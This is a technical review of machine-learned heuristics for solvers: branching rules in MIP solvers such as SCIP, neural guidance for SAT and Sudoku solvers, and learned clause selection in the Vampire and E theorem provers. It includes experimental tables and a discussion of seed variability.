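The researchers compared SCIP's default rule and the 64,000-parameter network with formulas that predict the strong-branching score. Each formula starts from 101 numbers about a candidate variable, such as its distance from a whole number and how many constraints contain it, and can also use their squares and pairwise products. The researchers fitted the formulas with lasso, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, leaving about 300 to 2,000 terms.

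The team fitted one set of formulas to many small problems and used it at every size. They fitted a second set to a tenth as much data, taken from problems of the size they would test. The results on the large problems of two families were:

| Branching rule | Set covering: runs finished | Mean seconds | Mean nodes | Independent set: runs finished | Mean seconds | Mean nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
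| SCIP's default | 65 | 1,281 | 89,785 | 41 | 1,173 | 21,163 |
| Network, graphics card | 63 | 1,515 | 59,478 | 20 | 1,818 | 42,459 |
| Network, processor | 19 | 3,250 | same trees | 20 | 1,982 | same trees |
| Formula fitted to small problems | 69 | 1,196 | 74,019 | 34 | 974 | 17,274 |
| Formula fitted to large problems | 67 | 1,205 | 75,031 | 40 | 500 | 10,047 |

The means are geometric and leave out problems that no rule solved. An unfinished run counts as 3,600 seconds and is assigned the largest node count of any finished run in its group, so the tree sizes are rough. SCIP's own count is too low because it excludes some of the work in trial splits.

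The network copied strong branching more accurately than the formulas did in all four problem families. On small set-covering problems, it matched strong branching's choice 62.4% of the time, against 57.8% for the better formula. On large ones, its search trees were about a fifth smaller than that formula's. The solver was still slower with the network, even on a graphics card, because each choice took longer.

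The solver finished 19 set-covering runs with the network on a CPU and 63 with it on a GPU. The network makes the same choices on both, so the difference comes entirely from computing speed. Someone who tested only the CPU version would conclude that the network severely slows the solver, but the GPU version roughly matches the default branching rule.

The independent-set results have a different cause. The network's search trees were about four times as large as those of the formula fitted to large problems, so the graphics card hardly helped. On small problems, the network had matched the expert more often than either formula did, but that advantage did not carry over to large ones.

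The gain from a learned rule over SCIP's default also varied. On medium-sized auctions, the better formula cut the mean time from 18 seconds to 8.6. On large set-covering problems the gain was about 7%, and on large independent-set problems the default rule finished the most runs. A fitted rule also has an advantage in this comparison because the default has to work on every kind of problem.

These experiments measure workload and coverage effects but not the selection effect. A network of points can have many independent sets of the same maximum size, and the experiments do not record which of these optimal solutions the solver returned.

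### How short a formula can be

Bayramoğlu and colleagues then refitted the formulas for small problems with a cap on the number of terms. With about 25 terms, the solver finished 59 large set-covering runs instead of 69, and the mean time rose from 1,196 to 1,464 seconds, slower than the default rule. Large auctions took 118 seconds instead of 110, and large facility-location problems took about as long as before. On large independent-set problems, the formulas with about 25 terms did better than those with about 500.

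In eleven of the twelve combinations of problem family and size, the solver was faster on average with formulas of about 25 terms than with SCIP's default branching rule. A formula short enough to write on one page can therefore provide much of the gain from a learned rule on these families.

The products matter more than the number of terms. Formulas without squares or products finished only 45 large set-covering runs, fewer than the formulas with about 25 terms, and 7 large independent-set runs, compared with 34 for the full formulas.

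The team also looked for terms that recur. They had fitted five formulas for each family, and in the versions with about 500 terms, four terms appeared in all 20:

- the square of the smallest right-hand side among the constraints that contain the variable;
- the variable's distance from the nearest whole number, multiplied by its largest weighted coefficient in a constraint that the current solution meets exactly;
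- its distance from the next whole number up, multiplied by its current value;
- its distance from the next whole number up, multiplied by its distance from the next one down.

The last term is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for a variable at 3.6, close to the maximum of 0.25 that a variable reaches halfway between two whole numbers. Such a variable has to move a fair distance whichever way the solver splits, so the objective value is likely to worsen in both halves, which gives the variable a high product score in strong branching. If a variable can only be 0 or 1, the third term equals the last, because the variable's current value is also its distance from 0. The weight in the second term measures how much the optimal objective value would change if the constraint were slightly looser. That term is large for a variable that is far from a whole number and has a large coefficient in a constraint that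 strongly affects the objective value.

Other terms matter only in some families. The square of a variable's average coefficient, for example, has a large weight in set covering but not in independent set. Overlapping terms can replace one another, so a term's absence does not show that what it measures is irrelevant. The formulas describe what predicts strong branching's scores, but the neural network may use something else.

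Another way to get a readable branching rule, besides fitting one, is to have a language model help write it as a program, as in *LLM4Branch* (2026).

### The effect of luck

Solving times can vary greatly even when the heuristic stays the same. *Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming* (Lodi and Tramontani, 2013) describes a sports-scheduling problem that one version of the commercial solver CPLEX solved without branching on a Linux computer. The same version needed 1,426 nodes on a computer with a different operating system and processor.

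Tied scores are one cause. When several variables share the best score, a solver usually takes the first in its list, so reordering the list changes the choice. Different computers also round numbers slightly differently, which can create or break a tie. A different choice near the top of the tree can then change everything below it.

Solver developers imitate this effect by using a random seed to change how the program breaks ties or by shuffling the problem's rows and columns. Lodi and Tramontani report an experiment in which SCIP solved 67 problems, each in 100 shuffled versions. The slowest run took 1.29 times as long as the fastest on the least variable problem and 915 times as long on the most variable.

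They also ran CPLEX on 3,121 problems with two seeds, and the search took a different path on 2,264 of them. With the second seed, the solver was at least 10% faster on 581 problems and at least 10% slower on 588, so average speed hardly changed. But on the 236 hardest problems, the solver appeared 8% slower with the second seed. If a new branching rule had an 8% effect on those problems, it would have been indistinguishable from chance variation between seeds.

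A badly chosen set of test problems can make luck look like an improvement. Matteo Fischetti and Michele Monaci selected 38 problems that had been hard for CPLEX. They made nine copies of the set, adding to each problem a constraint that ruled out no solutions but changed the order of the variables. Eight of the nine copies ran 8% to 25% faster than the originals. The selection had favoured problems on which the original run was unlucky, so almost any change would have helped. A learned rule has the same unearned advantage if it is tested only on problems that were hard for the old rule.

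A claim about a heuristic's influence needs a baseline showing how much the results vary when only the random seed changes. Gurobi, which sells a solver, advises users never to compare alternatives on a single run of each. The experiments by Gasse, Gupta and Bayramoğlu and their colleagues all run each problem with several seeds.

How much solving time varies between random seeds depends on the problems. In Gasse and colleagues' tests, the network's time on a given problem typically varied by 3% for large set covering, where many runs hit the time limit, and by 110% for medium independent set. Bayramoğlu and colleagues' 7% gain on 20 large set-covering problems is weak evidence that their formula beats the default rule. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for halving the time on medium auctions, or for finishing 63 runs instead of 19 with identical choices.

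### Learning without an expert

A network that copies strong branching also copies its mistakes. Strong branching looks only one split ahead, and *Improving Full Strong Branching Decisions by Incorporating Additional Information* (2025) reports that modifying its scores reduced the mean tree size by 22% to 35% on the problems the solver finished. But Dey, Dubey and colleagues (2021) found that strong branching's trees were at most twice the smallest possible size on every problem they tested, so a better choice of variables could not have cut those trees by more than half.

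Reinforcement learning trains a branching rule by trial and error. Strang and colleagues' system, PlanB&B, loses one point for every branching decision, so it learns to build small trees. It also learns to predict how the search would continue after a split, and during training it uses those predictions to look ahead, much as a game-playing program does. In the main tests it chose variables without looking ahead, to save time.

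PlanB&B solved problems of its training size in about 10% less time on average than a network trained to imitate strong branching, although its search trees were about 5% larger. The imitating network was faster on larger problems. On independent-set problems of the training size, PlanB&B made the same choice as strong branching 39% of the time, compared with 45% for the imitating network. A rule can therefore agree with strong branching less often and still do well, presumably because several choices at a node are often about equally good.

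Strang and colleagues also ran SCIP with a rule that picks variables at random. These are the mean solving times in seconds on their larger problems:

| Branching rule | Set covering | Auctions | Independent set | Knapsack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 842 | 749 | 2,102 | 71 |
| SCIP's default | 48 | 15 | 90 | 22 |
| Imitating network | 23 | 9.4 | 39 | 44 |
| PlanB&B | 46 | 9.1 | 41 | 51 |

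On the first three families, random choice took at least 17 times as long as any other rule, and the other rules were within about a factor of two of one another. The solver depends heavily on having a sensible branching rule, but much less on which one. On knapsack problems, the default rule beat both networks, and even random choice took only about three times as long.

### Problems outside the training family

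Each network and formula above was trained and tested on a single family of problems. *A Distance Metric for Mixed Integer Programming Instances* (2025) notes that researchers usually test such models on larger problems of the same type, and that the models still struggle with other types.

Zarpellon, Jo and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterizing Branch-and-Bound Search Trees to Learn Branching Policies*, studied learned branching rules using 27 varied problems from public collections, 19 for training and 8 for testing. To isolate the effect of branching, they gave the solver the optimal objective value in advance and turned off its separate methods for finding solutions, so it only had to prove that no better solution existed.

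Gasse and colleagues' network, retrained on the 19 problems, matched strong branching's choice only 15% of the time on the test problems. With this network, the solver ran out of time in 24 of 135 runs on the whole collection. On one test problem, the solver finished with an average of 1,658 nodes using random branching, but reached nearly 46,000 with the network and still hit the time limit in at least one run. Nineteen problems are very few for a network designed to learn from thousands of similar ones, but a company with a varied workload might not have more.

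Zarpellon and colleagues' own network receives statistics about the search rather than the problem's constraints. These statistics include the depth of the current node, how fast the tree is growing, and how each variable has performed so far. The solver finished every run with this network. Its trees on the test problems averaged 2,239 nodes, compared with about 33,700 for the retrained graph network and 713 for SCIP's default rule.

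The default rule's node count makes it look better than it is, because its trial splits can shrink the tree without adding to the count. *Measuring the impact of branching rules for mixed-integer programming* proposes a fairer measure that separates these side effects from the benefit of good branching choices. By that measure, the default rule's average rises from 713 to 1,277 nodes, which is still well below the network's.

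The more recent *Learning Branching Policies for MILPs with Proximal Policy Optimization* (Ben Mhamed, Kamal-Idrissi and El Fallah Seghrouchni, 2025) describes a rule that uses similar search statistics but is trained by reinforcement learning on 25 varied problems. On 33 easier test problems, it built smaller search trees than each of four earlier learned rules on at least 24, but smaller trees than SCIP's default rule on only six. On harder problems, where many runs hit the one-hour limit, it closed the gap between the bounds faster than the default on 47%.

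## Adding neural guidance to SAT and constraint solvers

A network for branch and bound can learn from strong branching, which immediately shows how much each split raises the bound. SAT solvers have no equally convenient expert. As *Boolean Satisfiability via Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, a clause-learning solver restarts and adds clauses during the search, so the effect of a choice may appear much later and in a different part of it. Speed is also a problem. In *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions*, Selsam and Bjørner (2019) note that a solver assigns tens of thousands of variables per second, while running their network once on an industrial problem can take hundreds of milliseconds or more. Most designs therefore consult the network rarely.

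### Ways to give advice

The design that uses the least computation runs the network once, before the search, as Tönshoff and Grohe's does. Other solvers call the network a limited number of times during the search, so that its output can reflect newly learned clauses. A network can also suggest a value for every variable, and the solver tries those values first. *Unsat Core Prediction through Polarity-Aware Representation Learning over Clause-Literal Hypergraphs* (2026) describes a compromise in which the network runs once but the solver returns to its predictions at regular intervals.

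How long the advice lasts depends on the solver's own variable scores. The solver that Samar and colleagues analysed shrinks old scores after each conflict, or contradiction. MiniSat, a compact solver that researchers often modify, does the same by multiplying them by 0.95. Even a variable that gains a point in every conflict can therefore have at most 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 points in MiniSat.

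Selsam and Bjørner's system, NeuroCore, replaces these scores with a network's predictions of which variables belong to an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the clauses that is already contradictory. The new scores average 10,000, but if a variable takes part in no further conflicts, its score drops from 10,000 to below 20 after 122 conflicts. At ten thousand conflicts per second, the rate Selsam and Bjørner assume, this takes about a hundredth of a second.

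The modified MiniSat called the network only once every 100 seconds, yet within the 5,000-second limit it solved 10% more problems from the 2018 SAT Competition than the original did. With the same change, two other solvers also improved: Glucose solved 11% more problems and Z3 solved 6% more. The advice had a lasting effect, presumably because a brief push towards certain variables leads the solver to learn clauses about them, and those clauses keep it searching the same part of the problem.

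In *Can Q-Learning with Graph Networks Learn a Generalizable Branching Heuristic* (2019), Kurin, Whiteson and colleagues let a network make the first decisions of a search and then handed control back to MiniSat. MiniSat's scores start at zero, so its early decisions are poorly informed. On small random formulas, the network cut the number of decisions by more than half, and it helped even when it made only the first ten.

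The first variable a solver branches on can affect its speed far more on a small problem than on a larger one. In *Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers*, Eriksson, Poesia and colleagues (2026) made the solver CaDiCaL start with a particular variable and put the others in random order. They tried 50 variables per problem, 1,000 times each. On a random formula with 100 variables, the best starting variable gave a speed-up of more than 2,200% over the median one. With 250 variables, the speed-up was 5.6%, and on four competition problems it ranged from 0.8% to 22.5%.

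Eriksson and colleagues then trained a network to suggest a complete starting order. It sometimes halved the work on random formulas with up to 200 variables, but made no clear difference on problems from the 2024 SAT Competition. They suspect the solver's own scores soon replace the suggested order. When they restored a suggested order at every restart, MiniSat became slower on larger problems. But restoring the order also interferes with the scores the solver has built up, so the experiment does not show whether the suggested order was replaced too early or was simply worse than the solver's own.

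### Correct and incorrect hints

Bertram and colleagues' Sudoku experiments separate the effects of good and bad hints. As described earlier, their system, G-RRM, made a simple backtracking solver more than 30 times as fast on the median 9×9 puzzle. They also had Glucose and CaDiCaL try the network's suggested truth value first for each variable. The network filled in the whole grid correctly on 91.1% of the 9×9 puzzles, 22.0% of the 16×16 puzzles and 51.1% of the 25×25 puzzles, which had more of their cells filled in at the start.

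When every hint was correct, every solver finished without a conflict. The table gives median solving times in milliseconds, excluding the time the network takes.

| Solver | Grid | All hints correct: unguided | All hints correct: guided | Some hints wrong: unguided | Some hints wrong: guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 9×9 | 18.2 | 0.61 | 41.5 | 42.6 |
| Glucose | 9×9 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
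| Glucose | 16×16 | 2.97 | 1.35 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Glucose | 25×25 | 6.20 | 5.31 | 6.54 | 6.49 |
| CaDiCaL | 9×9 | 5.46 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.88 |
| CaDiCaL | 16×16 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 22.9 | 23.0 |
| CaDiCaL | 25×25 | 72.4 | 71.7 | 77.3 | 77.3 |

On puzzles where the network made at least one mistake, the gain disappeared for all three solvers. Bertram and colleagues attribute this to the network's confidence, since it strongly favours one digit in most cells whether or not that digit is right. A wrong digit sends the solver into a part of the search space that contains no solution, and the solver loses about as much time there as the correct hints save.

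The hints made the worst searches longer, which the median alone does not show. Across all the 9×9 puzzles, the most dead ends the backtracking solver met on a single puzzle rose from 192,185 to 555,689. On 16×16 puzzles, Glucose's median number of conflicts fell from 93 to 43.5, but the 95th percentile rose from 284 to 396.

CaDiCaL gained almost nothing even from perfect hints, because on these puzzles it spends most of its time on overhead that does not depend on the number of conflicts. On 9×9 puzzles the hints raised its mean time from 4.3 to 4.8 milliseconds. Bertram and colleagues also point out that CaDiCaL keeps trying the suggested values after a restart, while Glucose can abandon them. They conclude that a solver can benefit from hints only if it can override them. Their timings are weak evidence for this conclusion, because perfect hints never need overriding and imperfect hints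 did not significantly change either solver's time.

One experiment compared two ways of recovering from bad hints in CP-SAT, a constraint solver. One drops the hints after ten conflicts, and the other tries to repair the inconsistent cells while keeping the rest. On 16×16 puzzles, repair cut the mean number of conflicts from 33 to 16 but raised the mean time from 24 to 97 milliseconds. CP-SAT's default settings, without any hints, were the fastest at every grid size.

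### Three or five calls per problem

*SAT-ACT* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of changing single decisions in CaDiCaL's search. The researchers stopped the solver at up to six points on each problem and tried up to 16 different next decisions at each point. Each trial changed only that decision, then let the solver continue by itself.

The network learned to rank decisions from pairs compared by three tests. The first favoured a decision if its run finished within the trial's limit and the other's did not. The second favoured a decision if its run needed less work by at least one of four measures and no more by the rest. The third favoured decisions that led almost directly to an answer. A pair was left unranked when the tests disagreed. Between 71% and 79% of pairs had a winner, although the margin could be as small as one step.

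The solver may call the network only a few times per problem, and each call proposes a decision at that point in the search. Sun and colleagues tested this on three families of formulas with 40 to 200 variables: random formulas, formulas whose variables form communities, and formulas in which some variables occur much more often than others. They also built earlier systems into the same version of CaDiCaL. The table shows how much each system changed the total number of conflicts compared with unguided CaDiCaL.

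| System | Calls | Random | Communities | Uneven occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-ACT | 3 | −38% | −11% | −33% |
| SAT-ACT | 5 | −42% | −21% | −44% |
| NeuroCore | 3 | −33% | −1% | −17% |
| NeuroCore | 5 | −38% | −6% | −22% |
| Kurin and colleagues' network | 5 | −24% | −7% | −4% |
| Tönshoff and Grohe's network | 1 | −27% | −23% | −20% |

Five calls removed between a fifth and almost half of the conflicts. Larger budgets generally helped more, though results went up and down from one budget to the next on the formulas with uneven occurrence.

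The number of calls is only a rough measure of how much the network influences the search. One call to NeuroCore resets the score of every variable, and the single call to Tönshoff and Grohe's network sets weights that affect every later choice of variable. That may be why one call to their network did as well as five calls to SAT-ACT on the formulas with communities.

As a control, Sun and colleagues trained a version of the network only to reproduce CaDiCaL's own decisions. A perfect copy would change nothing, yet with five calls this version reduced conflicts by 31%, 9% and 16% on the three families. A large part of the reduction on random formulas therefore does not require knowing which decisions work better than the solver's own. The training examples included late points in the search, when the solver's scores have become informative, so the network may have learned to make the kind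 of decisions at the start that CaDiCaL makes only later.

The effect was smaller on larger formulas. Using the same networks and three calls on formulas with 200 to 400 variables, Sun and colleagues found 28% fewer conflicts on the random family and about 4% fewer on each of the others. On the family with uneven occurrence, the median problem still took only about half as much work, measured by the number of values the solver filled in. The total hardly fell because most of it comes from a few very hard problems, and the network helped little on those.

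None of this made the solver faster on small formulas. CaDiCaL often solves them within milliseconds, while five calls to the network take about 70 to 100 milliseconds. To see whether the calls can save more time than they take, Sun and colleagues trained another network on older competition problems and tested it on all 1,200 main-track problems from the SAT Competitions of 2023 to 2025. They allowed 5,000 seconds and three calls per problem, and each call took eight to ten seconds.

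The guided solver finished 773 problems and the unguided one 768. On the 752 problems that both finished, they always agreed on whether the formula had a solution, as the soundness argument predicts. The comparison does not cover which solution each solver found, so it cannot show whether there was a selection effect.

Only the guided solver finished 21 of the problems, and only the unguided solver finished 16 others. If each of those 37 problems were equally likely to go to either solver, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time, so the gain in coverage could easily be luck. There is better evidence that guidance reduces solving time. On the 752 problems that both finished, the guided solver took 10% less time in total, including the network's time. It was faster on 448 of them, and chance alone would produce such a lopsided split less than once in a million tries.

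### A solver in which the network deletes candidates

The networks above only influence which option the solver tries first. Komissarov's Sudoku solvers also let the network rule options out. They follow a design from *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026), in which a network of 800,000 weights solved 99.999% of 422,786 very hard puzzles.

The program keeps a list of possible digits for each cell. In every round, the network assigns a probability to each remaining digit, and the program deletes those below 10%. If a round changes nothing, the program guesses a digit for some cell. In the original design, it starts again from the given digits when it reaches a contradiction.

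Komissarov tested whether a better search would solve more puzzles. The improved program could choose the next cell at random, choose the one with the fewest digits left, or use a learned rule. After a contradiction, it could restart or backtrack. When it backtracked, its parallel searches shared a list of completed grids that had failed the final check. All six combinations used the same trained network. AI agents wrote the code and ran the experiments under Komissarov's direction. Komissarov did not review every line, but a separately written checker agreed with the original one on all 25,231 test cases.

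Every combination solved all 180 of the 6×6 puzzles with 20 given digits, and the same 137 of 180 harder puzzles with 14 given digits. Allowing 60 rounds instead of five made no difference. But the search method greatly affected the workload. The versions that restarted completed a wrong grid 74,864 times, often repeating earlier ones, compared with 50 times for the versions that backtracked.

Komissarov ran the network once on each of the harder puzzles, before the program had made any guesses. On all 43 puzzles that the program failed to solve, this first pass deleted a digit that the solution needs. It deleted no such digit on the 137 puzzles that the program solved. Backtracking can undo only a guess and whatever followed from it, so it could not restore digits deleted before the first guess.

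Two more networks, trained from different random seeds, gave the same clean division, with 49 and 38 failures. Lowering the deletion threshold from 10% to 2% fixed none of the 43 failed puzzles, because the network had assigned the needed digits probabilities below 2%.

The first pass also left the search very little to do, reducing 99.8% of the blank cells in the harder puzzles to a single digit. The training encourages this because each puzzle has only one solution, which is the ideal output for the starting grid. An ordinary backtracking program with exact rules solves all these puzzles, typically in under a quarter of a millisecond, so the network's deletions caused failures that such a program would have avoided.

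The mistakes depended largely on the digit, although Sudoku's rules treat all digits alike. Komissarov therefore renamed the digits at random, ran the network, translated its output back, and repeated this with other random names. The program then deleted a digit only if every run had rejected it. With four runs per round, it solved all 180 puzzles. The first round still deleted a needed digit on 5% of them, but the program drew new names each time, so a later round or a parallel search could avoid the mistake. Running the network eight times without renaming the digits fixed none of the 43 mistakes. Averaging eight renamed runs solved 97.8% of the puzzles.

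The other fix is to rename the digits at random during training. On 9×9 puzzles with 25 given digits, three networks trained without renaming each solved at most one of 180 puzzles, while three trained with it each solved 173 or 174. Restarting with randomly chosen cells did exactly as well as backtracking with the learned rule. The first pass again caused every remaining failure, and using both fixes together eliminated these failures.

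Search did change accuracy on graph colouring, where each of 40 points must get one of three colours and no two linked points may match. The program started with no points coloured. Swapping two colours everywhere turns one valid colouring into another, so each point has every colour in some solution. The network therefore cannot correctly rule out any colour before the first guess. On the graphs with the fewest links, its first pass reduced only 1.4% of the points to a single colour.

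Komissarov compared the search methods on these graphs using three networks trained from different seeds. Backtracking solved more problems than restarting with all three, by 0.3, 4.5 and 3.8 percentage points. The simple rule of choosing the point with the fewest colours left beat a random choice in five of six comparisons. The learned rule did too, but it was no better overall than the simple one.

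The trained network still mattered more than the search. With backtracking and the learned rule, the three networks solved about 5%, 31% and 16% of the problems. At its standard settings, the program solved no problems on graphs averaging 3.5 or more links per point, although an ordinary solver typically solves them in about a millisecond. When Komissarov gave the program 12 times as much search on graphs averaging four links per point, it solved at most 2%. Training the network on four times as many example solutions raised this to 15%.

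### Ordering options and ruling them out

Bertram's and Komissarov's networks can both guess most of a Sudoku grid in one pass, but both are sometimes confident in a wrong digit. A wrong digit only slows Bertram and colleagues' solvers, because they can reject it and try another. If Komissarov's program deletes the right digit, it may fail to find the answer, because it never considers that digit again.

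If the program rules out options only by proof, the network can affect only the order of the search. That order matters more when the rules leave more options open. On 25×25 puzzles with about half the cells given, CP-SAT solved 92% without a conflict even with a simple fixed order, so a hint could hardly improve the search. If the network itself rules out options and the given digits let it fill in almost everything, the branching heuristic has almost nothing left to decide. Graph colouring from scratch is an intermediate case, because both the network's deletions and the program's guesses affect the result.

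A swap experiment can therefore mislead if it replaces the wrong component. Swapping only the branching rule in Komissarov's solver would not change which puzzles it solves, which might suggest that learning had little influence on the outcome. But keeping the branching rule and renaming the digits before each run of the network raises the number of solved puzzles from 137 to 180.

A network can also rule options out by deciding when to abandon a branch. Abandoning one by mistake can lose a solution, just as a wrong deletion can. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained networks of about six million weights both to choose the next step and to decide when to backtrack. When such a network received the full record of the search, it could make different decisions in identical positions, depending on how the search had reached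 them. Anyone trying to reproduce a decision would then need the whole history as well as the current position. Phua and colleagues removed this dependence by blocking the network's access to earlier steps.

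## Replacing clause selection in theorem provers

SAT solvers with learned guidance usually call the network a few times per problem and keep their own variable scores. In Vampire, the network instead scores every clause that joins the passive set, and these scores alone determine which clause the prover works on next.

Vampire proves statements in first-order logic, a language that can express much of mathematics and many claims about software. *The Vampire Diary* (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in software verification and as a helper for proof assistants, the programs in which people write computer-checked mathematics. A run normally ends when Vampire reports a theorem, reports a non-theorem or exceeds its budget (*When Agda met Vampire*, 2026). Clause selection mainly affects whether Vampire finds a proof within that budget, and which proof it finds.

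### Age and weight

Most of the clauses a prover selects turn out to be useless. Suda (2021), in *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History*, recorded 734 successful searches by Vampire. In those searches, the prover selected about 3.9 million clauses, and only 30,000 of them (less than 1%) appeared in a proof.

Hand-written heuristics usually alternate between selecting the oldest clause and the one with the fewest symbols. A clause's weight is its number of symbols, so "p(f(a)) or not q(a)" has weight 5, counting p, f, q and both occurrences of a. Light clauses are promising because small conclusions usually come from small premises, and the empty clause that ends the search is the smallest. Selecting old clauses keeps the search broad and fair.

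The prover keeps the same waiting clauses in two queues, one ordered by age and one by weight, and takes clauses from them in a fixed ratio. Vampire's default strategy alternates evenly between the two. The prover E often does better when it takes ten clauses by weight for every one by age. *Some Experiments with Twee-Style Goal-Directedness* (Schulz, 2026) used this mix as a baseline.

Schulz then changed only how E computes weight. The new rule counts a whole variable-free term as one symbol if the term occurs in the statement to be proved, so clauses containing such terms move forward in the queue. On 19,351 problems, with a minute of processor time for each, E settled 9,010 instead of 8,600. Proofs rose from 7,627 to 8,038, while the number of problems on which E showed that no proof exists went from 973 to 972. To show that no proof exists, a prover has to work through every clause that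 is not redundant, so the order presumably matters much less.

### ENIGMA and Deepire

*ENIGMA* (2017) began the current line of learned clause selection, using the theorem prover E. After each successful search, the system labels every selected clause positive if it ended up in the proof and negative if it did not. It trains a classifier on these examples, and in later searches E puts the clauses classified as positive at the front of an additional queue.

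The first classifiers were simple weighted sums of hand-chosen features. *ENIGMA-NG* (Chvalovský, Jakubův and colleagues, 2019) added decision trees and neural networks. ENIGMA's classifier can select either every clause or about half of them. Selecting half usually works better, because E's ordinary queues partly compensate for the classifier's overfitting to its training problems. *Hammering Mizar by Learning Clause Guidance* (Jakubův and Urban, 2019) reported that learned guidance let a single E strategy prove 70% more of the Mizar library.

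Deepire, the system in Suda's 2021 experiments, brought learned clause selection to Vampire. Its network receives only a clause's derivation history, not its content. For example, the input shows whether a clause came from an arithmetic axiom and two resolution steps, but all user-supplied clauses are represented identically. This unusual restriction makes the network fast, since a new clause's history is just its parents' histories plus one step.

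Suda tried the same trained network in several arrangements on 20,795 problems, with ten seconds for each:

| How Vampire used the network | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 756 |
| One queue, ordered by the network's score | 55 |
| One queue, approved clauses first and older ones before newer | 190 |
| Equal turns for the old queues and a queue ordered by score | 335 |
| Old queues, with two picks in three limited to approved clauses | 1,036 |
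| The same, with a slightly lower bar for approval | 1,066 |

The same network weights made the prover far worse or 41% better, depending on the code around them. When the network's scores dominated, the prover tended to pick larger and larger clauses and spent most of its time checking whether some clauses made others redundant. In the best arrangement, the network only sorted clauses into approved and not approved, and the prover chose among the approved ones using the old rules for clause age and weight.

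Leaving some picks to the old queues also protects against the classifier's mistakes. On problems held back from training, the classifier approved 86% of the clauses that belonged to a proof and rejected 81% of the others. A proof needs all of its clauses, and on most problems the classifier rejected at least one of them, so lowering the threshold for approval helped. Compared with the unguided run that supplied the training data, the best version solved 439 additional problems but failed on 107 that the earlier run had solved.

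### One score and one queue

A single queue ordered by score was the arrangement that worked in Suda's 2025 system, although it had done worst for Deepire. The newer network receives much more information about each clause, and its training compares clauses differently.

Before the search begins, a graph network processes the whole input problem once. The graph has points for clauses, terms, variables and symbols, with links such as the one between a term and the clause that contains it. Each point has a list of numbers, which the network updates in eight rounds using the lists of neighbouring points. The network then outputs 32 numbers for each symbol and each input clause. It does not use the names of symbols, because the same name may mean multiplication in one problem and something else in the next.

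During the search, the network does little computation for each new clause. One component combines the lists of the clause's parents with a list for the rule that produced it. Another works up from the clause's symbols to its terms and then to the whole clause, reusing stored results for terms that have occurred before. A final small network combines both results with twelve simple features, such as age and weight, to score the clause.

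The design generalises the old measures, age and weight. In Vampire, a clause's age is the depth of its derivation tree, and its weight is the number of nodes in its syntax tree. The design's two components traverse these same trees, so training could in principle rediscover either measure. The design also loses some information because it treats all variables alike. For example, r(X,Y) and r(Y,X) receive the same list.

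Suda fixed each clause's score for the whole search, partly because hand-written heuristics also depend little on how the search is going, and partly because a queue with changing scores would take a lot of computation to maintain. The network therefore can't prioritize one kind of clause early in the search and another kind later.

### The training rule

For training, the scores of the waiting clauses become probabilities. If clause C has score l(C), and P is the passive set, the probability of selecting C is

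π(C) = exp(l(C)) / Σ exp(l(D)), with the sum over all clauses D in P.

Suppose three clauses are waiting, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. When Vampire runs, it normally takes the clause with the highest score rather than drawing at random.

After a successful search, it is clear which of the waiting clauses ended up in the proof. Training adjusts the network's weights θ by the rule

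θ ← θ + α · mean of ∇ log π(C),

where α is a small step size and ∇ log π(C) is the direction in which a change in the weights raises log π(C) fastest. The rule averages over the waiting clauses that later appear in the proof, then over the steps of the search, and finally over the problems, so that a long search counts no more than a short one.

Suppose that only the clause with score 0 in the example belongs to the proof. The rule then pushes its score up with a strength of 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, and pushes the other two scores down with strengths of 0.67 and 0.24. If the clause already had a probability of 99%, the upward push would be only 0.01. The largest corrections therefore occur when the network scores a useful clause far below useless ones.

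ENIGMA's training compares useful clauses only with others that the prover selected, and pools clauses from all stages of the search. Suda's rule compares them with all the clauses that were waiting at the same moment, which is closer to the choice the prover has to make. The two systems differ in too many other ways to attribute the stronger performance of Suda's single queue to this difference alone.

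Training starts with successful searches by Vampire's default strategy. The guided prover then attempts all the training problems again, its successes supply new examples, and the cycle repeats. The network therefore learns directly only from problems that some version of the prover has solved. A cycle that began with a random network also overtook the default strategy, though it ended up performing less well than the cycle that began with the default strategy's searches. Suda attributes the random network's success mainly to the problem collection, which includes problems so easy that nearly random selection solves them.

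### Results on a varied collection

Suda tested the system on the 19,477 first-order problems in TPTP, a library of problems that researchers have collected from many fields over several decades. Suda used a random 15,000 for training and the other 4,477 for testing, with a limit of 30 billion processor instructions per problem, or about ten seconds. The network takes up less than 1.6 megabytes.

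In the basic experiment, the guided prover solved 17.8% more test problems than the default strategy. The gain rose to 20% when Suda collected several varied runs per problem in each cycle and gave extra weight to recently solved problems. The network's gain was much larger than the gain in the same test from AVATAR, which splits clauses into independent parts and was considered a major advance when Vampire adopted it.

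The network uses about a third of the budget, mostly to score clauses. In runs that end without a proof, loading the network takes about 0.5 billion instructions, the pass over the input problem 1.7 billion, and scoring clauses 9.4 billion. The guided prover needed 5.5 times fewer selections on average, and it needed more than the unguided prover on only 7.2% of the problems that both solved. But it solves nothing in roughly the first billion instructions because the network is still starting up, so the unguided prover is faster on very easy problems, even where it makes worse selections.

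Removing any one of the network's three parts (the derivation component, the syntax component or the twelve simple features) reduced performance only mildly, because the other two largely made up for the loss. With only one part left, the guided prover barely improved on the default strategy or did worse. Derivation history alone did better than syntax alone, so how a clause was derived seems to be at least as informative as what it contains.

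TPTP gives a problem a rating of 1.0 if no known system solved it in the latest evaluation. In a separate experiment, Suda trained on the whole first-order library with a budget of 100 billion instructions, about 39 seconds. Over 30 cycles, the guided prover solved 130 problems with this rating. They included 49 that no system had ever solved and eight for which nobody had known whether a proof existed.

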